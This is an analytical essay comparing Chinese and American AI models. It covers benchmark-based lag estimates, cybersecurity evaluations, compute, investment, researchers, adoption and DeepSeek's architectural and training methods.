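Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest general release, on 12. Many people asked whether China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), was the most detailed early attempt to estimate the gap in months. The figures below are all this one analyst's preliminary estimates, made within days of the announcement.

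| Lag | Index | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking, from neighbouring models | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 months | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Backward-looking, from trend lines | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 months | Not given |
| Backward-looking, from neighbouring models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 5.3 months | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Backward-looking, from trend lines | Epoch Capabilities Index | 6.1 months | Not given |
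| Forward-looking, to match Claude Mythos Preview | Epoch Capabilities Index | 11 months | 8.7 to 14.4 |

The "neighbouring models" method takes the American models ranked just above and just below Kimi K3 and measures the time since their release. On the Epoch index, these were GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. The "trend lines" method fits a smooth curve to each country's best models and measures the distance between the curves. It is less sensitive to the timing of individual releases, but slower to reflect a real change.

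The two indexes' results differ mainly because they weight tests differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines test results using its own weights. According to the analyst scaling01, 58 per cent of the weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems. Kimi K3 did well on these tasks and ranked third on this index. The analyst considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

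The research group Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index using a more elaborate form of item response theory than CAISI does. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected benchmark score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which shows how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult tests, a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, but from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. A raw difference in scores therefore means little unless one knows which test it comes from.

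Kimi K3 received a preliminary 155.5 on this index, with a likely range of 153.9 to 158.2. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks contained little serious mathematics and no cybersecurity.

The Epoch scale also has an arbitrary zero. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty fits the data equally well. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns in its *FAQ* that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". Quoting Kimi K3's lag on this index as a percentage would therefore be as wrong as it was on the Arena.

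The eleven-month estimate needs more caution than the others because Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The analyst instead converted Anthropic's own figure into an estimated score of 161, with a likely range of 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch and less than eight months after Kimi K3's announcement in July 2026. The range in the table leaves out the uncertainty in the score of 161, so the true range is wider. Moonshot's trend alone gives a date in late December 2026.

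Mythos Preview does not affect the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because the neighbouring-models method considers only the American models closest to Kimi K3, which was well below Mythos Preview. This is a general weakness of the backward-looking lag measured this way. The lag stays the same until the follower releases its next model, even if the leader jumps far ahead.

The long-term forecasts conflict even more. If the trends on each index continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch index. Both forecasts extend a curve into the future. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single curve can describe even the past. They compared open and closed models, not countries, and divided the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. At the start of each era,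 a leading laboratory jumped ahead, and the others then worked out how it had done so. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. This is a good objection to extrapolating a single trend far ahead, although three eras is a small sample and the researchers chose their tests partly by personal taste.

### Weights, release dates and unreleased models

CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so a benchmark counts for more if its domain has fewer tests. On the nine tests alone, ARC-AGI-2 would get a fifth of the total weight because it was the only test of abstract reasoning, while each mathematics test would get a fifteenth. The three tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst would together get half. The true shares differ somewhat because CAISI's full calculation used 16 benchmarks. Giving most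 of the weight to science and mathematics could produce a much smaller gap from the same results.

A single score can also hide important differences between skills. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. By contrast, Kimi K3 was close to the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index but weaker in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it failed to gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from that benchmark alone, so its score is less certain than the other models'.

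All of these lags are calculated from release dates, which do not show when a company finished a model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the launch. Counting from that day would lengthen the forward-looking estimate from eleven months to more than twelve. Release dates make the American lead look about a month too short if American companies spend longer on safety tests before release, as scaling01 believes, but too long if a Chinese company holds back a finished model.

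Unreleased models raise a similar problem. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only publicly released models. The analyst suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models in July, which is likely, but outsiders cannot test them. Whether to count such models depends on the purpose of the comparison. A military planner worries about the best model a rival possesses, while a company choosing software cares only about what it can buy. CAISI's cyber tests suit the planner's purpose better, because CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers do not get them in that form.

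### Cost

None of these scores include price, so they favour whoever can spend most. Ranking models by the best answer they give for one dollar could put the countries in a different order.

CAISI assessed cost separately, by looking for American models similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability and price. It found only one, GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Prices per token would have been a poor guide to these costs, since DeepSeek V4 Pro's price was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's for input tokens but about a quarter lower for output tokens.

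The comparison can support either country's narrative. A Chinese company offered its best model at a competitive price, and an American company offered a small model that was almost as capable.

### CAISI as an interested party

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which restricts chip exports to China. A report that China is well behind makes those restrictions look effective. NIST's 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, warned that DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship might endanger American national security. Readers can therefore reasonably ask whether CAISI chose tests that would make DeepSeek V4 Pro look bad.

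CAISI responds that it committed to its test suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it could not have run more tests and published only the nine with favorable results, but an evaluator can still choose tests it expects a rival's model to fail. CAISI also did not promise to keep the same suite. By July its results no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, and it had added a new hacking benchmark, so the lags it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are not strictly comparable.

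PortBench is the hardest part to check because CAISI wrote it, keeps the questions secret, and had not yet released a detailed description when it published the evaluation. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is fair. CAISI was also selective in one chart, which showed only the tests in its own suite on which DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind, and placed it next to a chart of the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported.

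Several facts support CAISI's assessment. It ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check its set-up. It published scores on which DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, and reported the model's low cost. The pattern does not depend on PortBench, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was just as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which a private foundation created.

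Other estimates come from organisations with different interests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI is not part of any government, though Google DeepMind paid for the research behind its index. The British government's AI Security Institute ran 70 narrow cybersecurity tests, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The institute put recent open models, including DeepSeek's, four to seven months behind. It works closely with CAISI, so its results are only a partly independent check. DeepSeek had the strongest reason to report a small gap, but still estimated three to six months.

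CAISI's figure is therefore at the high end of a fairly consistent set of estimates. Even without its evaluation, there is good evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro was several months behind. Anyone who distrusts CAISI has as much reason to distrust the two-month figure, which rests on tests that DeepSeek chose to report.

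## What the measurements show: models, chips, money, people and use

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover one model in one spring, but American developers have led continuously over a longer period, usually by several months. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months. Kimi K2 Thinking was typical. Moonshot released it in November 2025 with a score of about 145, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, almost seven months earlier.

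Those data run to December 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, found that the gap narrowed rapidly in 2026. According to China Daily, it put the gap at 15 per cent early in the year, about 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article does not explain what scale the percentages refer to, so the 3 per cent figure may be as uninformative as Stanford HAI's 2.7 per cent. But the downward trend is informative if Bloomberg Intelligence used the same scale throughout.

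However, Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). This drop is consistent with a narrowing gap between the best Chinese model and the leader, because a ranking counts how many models are ahead, not how far ahead they are.

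### Open against closed

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones can give a different answer from comparing Chinese models with American ones. Many recent figures make the first comparison, but people often read them as the second, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

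*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index meant for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because Raschka counts to the present, whereas CAISI and scaling01 stop counting when the follower releases its model.

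Raschka also measured the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which had 323 points and was 177 days behind the best closed model. The best closed model is therefore about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, which is about three months ahead of the best American one. American and Chinese officials could each cite Raschka's figures to show that their own country leads.

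The lag between open and closed models has sometimes been between American companies. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it was released in July 2024. Among the Chinese releases that Raschka lists, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. This fits the view that China is catching up, but it covers only three releases, and Epoch AI's index gave Kimi K3 a much longer lag.

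| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese against best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight against best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) against best public closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open) against best public closed models | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
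| Best open-weight against best closed models, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Where Chinese models are strong and weak

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by type of work. Kimi K3 entered in first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done through a computer's command line, it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on FrontierSWE, a test of repairing real software, where it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5.

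The largest gap was in professional knowledge work graded by experts, where Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points. If that scale works like the Arena's, people would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also weaker on long documents. Given a million-token text with several facts hidden in it, it found 41 per cent of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent. A lawyer searching thousands of pages would therefore see a large gap, even though a programmer building websites might see none.

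Mozilla campaigns for open software, and most of these results come from the companies that make the models. Both are reasons to trust the weaknesses Mozilla admits more than the strengths it lists.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability more thoroughly than most other skills. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

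The average understates how dangerous Kimi K3 could be when used by a patient attacker. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had a path that its designers had left open on purpose, no penalty for setting off alarms, and no defenders, who in a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

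*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the closed frontier in hacking, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. Both of these models are Chinese and the closed models were American, so here the comparison is also between the two countries. The gap was wider on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, though AISI had fewer long tests and gave them less weight.

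AISI also found that the Chinese models were much cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices, to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level according to Mozilla. Even if the whole bill had risen 4.6-fold, the run would cost less than $6.

AISI warned that the shorter lag might not last. The Chinese models it tested matched American ones from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had seen.

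Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, was an early test of whether Chinese developers could match those advances. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai's own results, reported by the technology news site KrASIA, only partly support that headline. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with 83.8 per cent. But on ExploitBench, which requires a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent.

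CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That ranking does not show how far GLM-5.3 is from the best closed models. The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other open model, but remained behind the leaders.

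Epoch AI gives the clearest estimate of the gap in months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, and finds that its cyber score matches that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap is longer than the three months Raschka gives for general ability, but the two estimates use different tests, models and dates.

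CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity than overall, while Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern. The size of the gap for Chinese models in a given field seems to depend heavily on the individual model.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Like CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro, all of these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. Epoch AI's data lists an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no score. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security specialists, as Fasano and colleagues explain. AISI could test it, but an ordinary benchmark company might not be able to.

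The effect on a lag depends on how long each side waits between finishing a model and releasing it:

real lag = public lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

Suppose that the public lag is three months, that Anthropic waited four months before releasing its model, and that Moonshot waited one. The real lag would be six months. If both companies had waited equally long, it would be three. Outsiders rarely know these waiting times, which can change from one model to the next.

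The lag between public models is more likely to understate the real gap than to overstate it. American companies have good reasons to hold back their strongest hacking models, and they can keep earning money from the models they already sell. A Chinese company that wants foreign developers to adopt its open-weight model gains little by keeping it secret. Even Z.ai, which was worried about GLM-5.3, delayed releasing the weights by only two weeks.

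### Chips and electricity

China's largest disadvantage is in compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 6 November 2026) compared Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger is one of the largest in China, but Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

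Chinese companies have spread their chips over many sites, so the one-fourteenth ratio is more relevant to training a single giant model than to comparing China's and America's total compute.

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, so power is not the obstacle. Huawei's best AI chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Cheap and plentiful power can make up for that inefficiency, but it can't make up for Huawei producing far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

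Chinese developers have nevertheless built strong models with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. The gap is wider between DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The two models came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and scored about the same, but Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train.

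The comparison makes DeepSeek look somewhat more efficient than it was. R1 is a reasoning model, which uses extra compute every time it answers, and training on stronger models' outputs may have saved some Chinese developers much work. Grok 3 also used an unusually large amount of compute to reach that score. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with Liang's 2024 estimate that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result.

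A shortage of chips may now hurt Chinese companies more when they serve models to millions of customers than when they train them. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the shortage limits how quickly these companies can meet growing demand. It quotes two analysts who disagree about the American export controls. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research considers the controls partly successful because China struggles to make chips cheaply and in large numbers, although many foreign chips still arrive through the grey market and Chinese companies can rent compute abroad. Paul Triolo thinks the attempt to slow China's advanced AI has failed in many respects. Both may be right, since a company can train a competitive model and still lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

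### Money

The gap in private investment is even larger than the gap between the two data centres. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one.

That ratio overstates the American advantage because it leaves out Chinese government investment. China's national and local governments run "guidance funds", which use public money to buy shares in companies and attract private investors. The economists Beraja, Peng and colleagues estimated that these funds invested about $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year. The annual amounts probably rose over time, but even several times that average would leave China far behind the United States.

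The private figures also omit what large companies such as Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent spend on AI from their own revenue. A dollar buys more engineering work in China, where engineers earn less.

Annual investment totals can also change quickly. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, worth roughly $7 billion, equalled more than half of what private investors had put into all Chinese AI companies the year before. Until then, DeepSeek had hardly appeared in the investment statistics, despite being one of the country's most important AI companies. Investment is a poor guide to the quality of a country's models, but a better guide to how many data centres its companies can afford.

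### Researchers and papers

The figures for AI researchers depend on whether one counts where they studied or where they work. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 47 per cent of the top fifth of AI researchers had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China.

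The United States therefore owed much of its lead to people who had moved there, as Schmidt had argued in 2017. That advantage was shrinking. In 2019 the United States had employed 59 per cent of this group and China 11 per cent. The study predates DeepSeek's fame, which gave talented graduates another reason to stay in China.

According to Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index*, China produced about 23 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2023, more than any other country, but American institutions contributed more of the 100 most cited papers. Neither count is a good guide to the methods behind today's best models, because companies in both countries keep some of their most valuable results secret. Chinese developers who publish technical reports with their open-weight models may look more inventive by this measure than American developers who publish little, though American developers looked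 more inventive when Google published the transformer.

### Which models developers use

OpenRouter gives software developers access to models from many companies through one connection, and it publishes how much text each model processes. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first with about 85 trillion tokens and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash ranked third with about 55 trillion, according to China Daily.

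These figures cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter. They exclude, for example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI and people who use ChatGPT or Doubao on their phones. Developers who compare many models are also more likely than others to switch to a cheap one.

Token counts also measure volume, so they favour models with low prices. A company may send millions of simple requests to DeepSeek and a few difficult ones to Claude, yet pay Anthropic more. Mozilla's survey of professional developers gives another reason for caution, because open models reached production (a finished product that customers use) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to a lack of good tools for running open models, not to the models' ability.

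The OpenRouter figures are still bad news for the United States if the race is for users, as the American story has it. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology. Many developers who are free to choose have chosen Chinese models, though they may still run them on American chips.

### Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion

Most of the indicators so far concern who makes AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power depends more on who uses AI.

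Ding starts from the idea of a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry, and needs many further inventions before it brings large gains. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after engineers had redesigned whole factories around electric power. The country where the technology spreads furthest therefore benefits most, even if another country invented it.

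Ding's historical cases support this. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead economically because machine tools spread through so many of its industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics and seemed about to overtake the United States, but American companies adopted computers more widely. Ding thinks the decisive factor in such cases is a large supply of ordinary engineers, along with close links between universities and businesses, and that a few brilliant laboratories are not enough.

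If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models matters very little, because competitors have decades to adopt what the leader invents. His argument depends on AI resembling earlier technologies. Aschenbrenner rejects that assumption, and if he is right, there won't be decades for diffusion to matter.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

In a 2023 article in the *Review of International Political Economy*, Ding argued that observers overrate China because they look at research spending, patents and famous companies. He divided the Global Innovation Index's indicators into those measuring a country's ability to innovate and those measuring its ability to spread innovations. China ranked, on average, about 14th on the first group and 47th on the second. He called this gap a *diffusion deficit* and compared it to the Soviet Union's after the Second World War, when Soviet scientists did outstanding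 work that the rest of the economy failed to use.

This is nearly the opposite of the Stimson Center's view that China may be years ahead in using AI. Ding's ranks predate ChatGPT and mostly describe older technology, so they cannot show which country is ahead now. Newer data give conflicting results.

Microsoft estimated that 28.3 per cent of working-age people in the United States and 16.3 per cent in China used AI tools in the second half of 2025. It based these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access, so they could easily miss people who use Doubao or DeepSeek on a Chinese phone.

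The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys Chinese internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. That is more than twice Microsoft's rate for China, although Microsoft measured a later period. A similar survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 54.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, which is also much higher than Microsoft's figure. The gap between the two surveys looks larger than it is because the Chinese one includes children and old people in its total.

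Both pairs of figures show a larger share of Americans than Chinese using AI, which supports Ding. But the number of Chinese users roughly doubled in six months, from about 249 million in December 2024, and already exceeded the entire American population. The absolute number may matter more than the share to a company that wants customers or a government that wants total economic output.

According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000. China is therefore unlikely to have a general inability to spread technology. But many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements and use little or no AI, so the figures are better evidence about automation than about the adoption of language models.

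Evidence on companies is thinner. Triolo told Zheng that Chinese businesses may be adopting AI faster than American ones, and that Chinese consumers fear it less, but the article gives no figures for either claim. In Mozilla's survey, 14 per cent of developers in Greater China said it was difficult to fit open models into existing systems, compared with 21 per cent in North America. This is weak evidence against Ding's diagnosis, because the survey had only about 200 respondents in Greater China, and all of them were developers rather than, for example, managers of an ordinary factory in Anhui.

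The newer data therefore support a weaker version of Ding's claim. In 2025 China was still behind in the share of people using AI, but it was catching up quickly and was well ahead in industrial robots. China launched the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to close this gap in adoption, too recently for much effect to show in these figures. Ding's theory is about productivity growth over decades, so three years of data on chatbot use, however accurate, could not confirm or refute it.

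Ding's argument also affects how to interpret the OpenRouter ranking. Developers who use DeepSeek outside China spread a Chinese invention through other economies. If an American start-up becomes more productive by running a Chinese model, much of the gain stays in the United States. By Ding's standard, China's open-weight models could strengthen its rival, unless they also bring Chinese companies customers or influence over technical standards.

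Supporters of each national story can choose from all these figures. The table matches each story with the indicators that suit it best.

| Story | Preferred indicators | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| America is racing China to AGI | Months of lead, compute, private investment | Price, everyday use, Chinese state funds |
| America is racing China for users | Share of the world's AI that runs on American technology | Chinese models on American chips, which count for both sides |
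| China is catching up | Percentage gap between the best public models | Unreleased models, weak fields, the shortage of chips |
| China puts AI to use | Number of AI users, robot installations | The share of people using AI, whether the robots use AI, gains in productivity |
| China needs original innovation | Breakthroughs that begin in China | The value of improving known methods |
| Europe has fallen behind | Number of notable models, venture capital | ASML, the growing use of AI by businesses |
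| Europe depends on others | European companies' share of cloud services and AI chips | The price and quality of European alternatives |

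## Copying or inventing: the dispute over Chinese AI research

Chinese companies have come within months of the leading American companies with far less compute and private investment. Americans often explain this by saying that China copies. That explanation combines three claims: Chinese developers take data or model outputs without permission, they add little of their own, and they could not keep pace without a leader to follow. Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

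The claim about originality is the easiest to check, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods and laboratories elsewhere can try them. Three methods from DeepSeek's papers are good test cases.

### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it looks back over the text so far. For every earlier token it has a *key*, which works like a label, and a *value*, which holds the content. It compares the new token's *query* with all the keys and blends the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. Many "heads" do this in parallel. The model keeps the old keys and values in memory to avoid recalculating them, and this key-value cache grows with the text:

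cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) applies the formula to Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 two-byte numbers per head. Each token takes 327,680 bytes, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte AI chip.

Google researchers had already found two ways to shrink the cache. In multi-query attention (2019), all heads share one set of keys and values, and in grouped-query attention (2023), each group of heads shares a set. Both methods make the model somewhat worse, according to *Towards Economical Inference* (2025).

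DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of each token by a matrix that compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent vector.
2. It stores only this vector and a small extra key that records the token's position.
3. When it needs the keys and values, it reconstructs them for every head by multiplying the stored vector by other matrices.

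The model learns these matrices in training, so it also learns which information it can discard. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a cache of 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, both of which use grouped-query attention. At that size, the cache for the 128,000-token text would take about 9 gigabytes. The cache still grows in proportion to the text, so very long documents still need a lot of memory.

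Liang credited this memory-saving design to a young researcher in his 2024 interview. In December 2025, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3, which has almost the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3.

### Fine-grained mixture-of-experts

After attention, each layer of an ordinary model passes the token through a large network. A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5 per cent) for each token.

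Earlier designs often had only 8 or 16 experts. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, identified two problems with this. Each expert had to learn a jumble of unrelated subjects, and several experts learned the same common knowledge. To solve the first, they split each expert into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them, which leaves computation unchanged. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 of 64 and has more than 4.4 billion. To solve the second, they set aside a few "shared" experts that process every token.

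DeepSeekMoE describes a 16-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA2 7B with only about 40 per cent of the computation. The paper builds on work from outside China, including Google's GShard, and credits the first version of the shared expert to Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft.

DeepSeek-V3 added a new way to spread the work among its experts. Routers tend to favour a few experts, leaving the others untrained. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small positive or negative number that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

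Alibaba then showed that DeepSeek's shared experts were optional. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model has 128 small experts, uses eight at a time and has no shared experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Alibaba balanced the load across whole training batches and let common skills develop among the ordinary experts.

Adoption abroad is harder to trace for mixture of experts than for latent attention. *LIMINAL* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 4 also uses a mixture of experts, but Meta could have taken the general idea from Google.

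### Group relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt problems and makes its successful attempts more likely. It requires a baseline for how well the model usually does, because a correct answer should count for more if the model usually gets the question wrong. In 2017 OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict the expected reward. The critic is often another copy of the main model, so it needs a lot of memory.

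Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the critic. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right ones. GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

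However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more answers per question, because it judges each answer only against the rest of its group. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a variant that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, discards such groups.

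GRPO spread quickly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO, attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1. Meta used GRPO in its SWE-RL project to train a model to repair software. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), that model solved 41 per cent of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a record for models of its size.

### How original is this work?

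All three methods improve on designs from the United States. The claim that Chinese developers add little of their own is still wrong, because Western companies adopted some of these improvements for good technical reasons. Much American research, such as grouped-query attention, also improves on existing designs.

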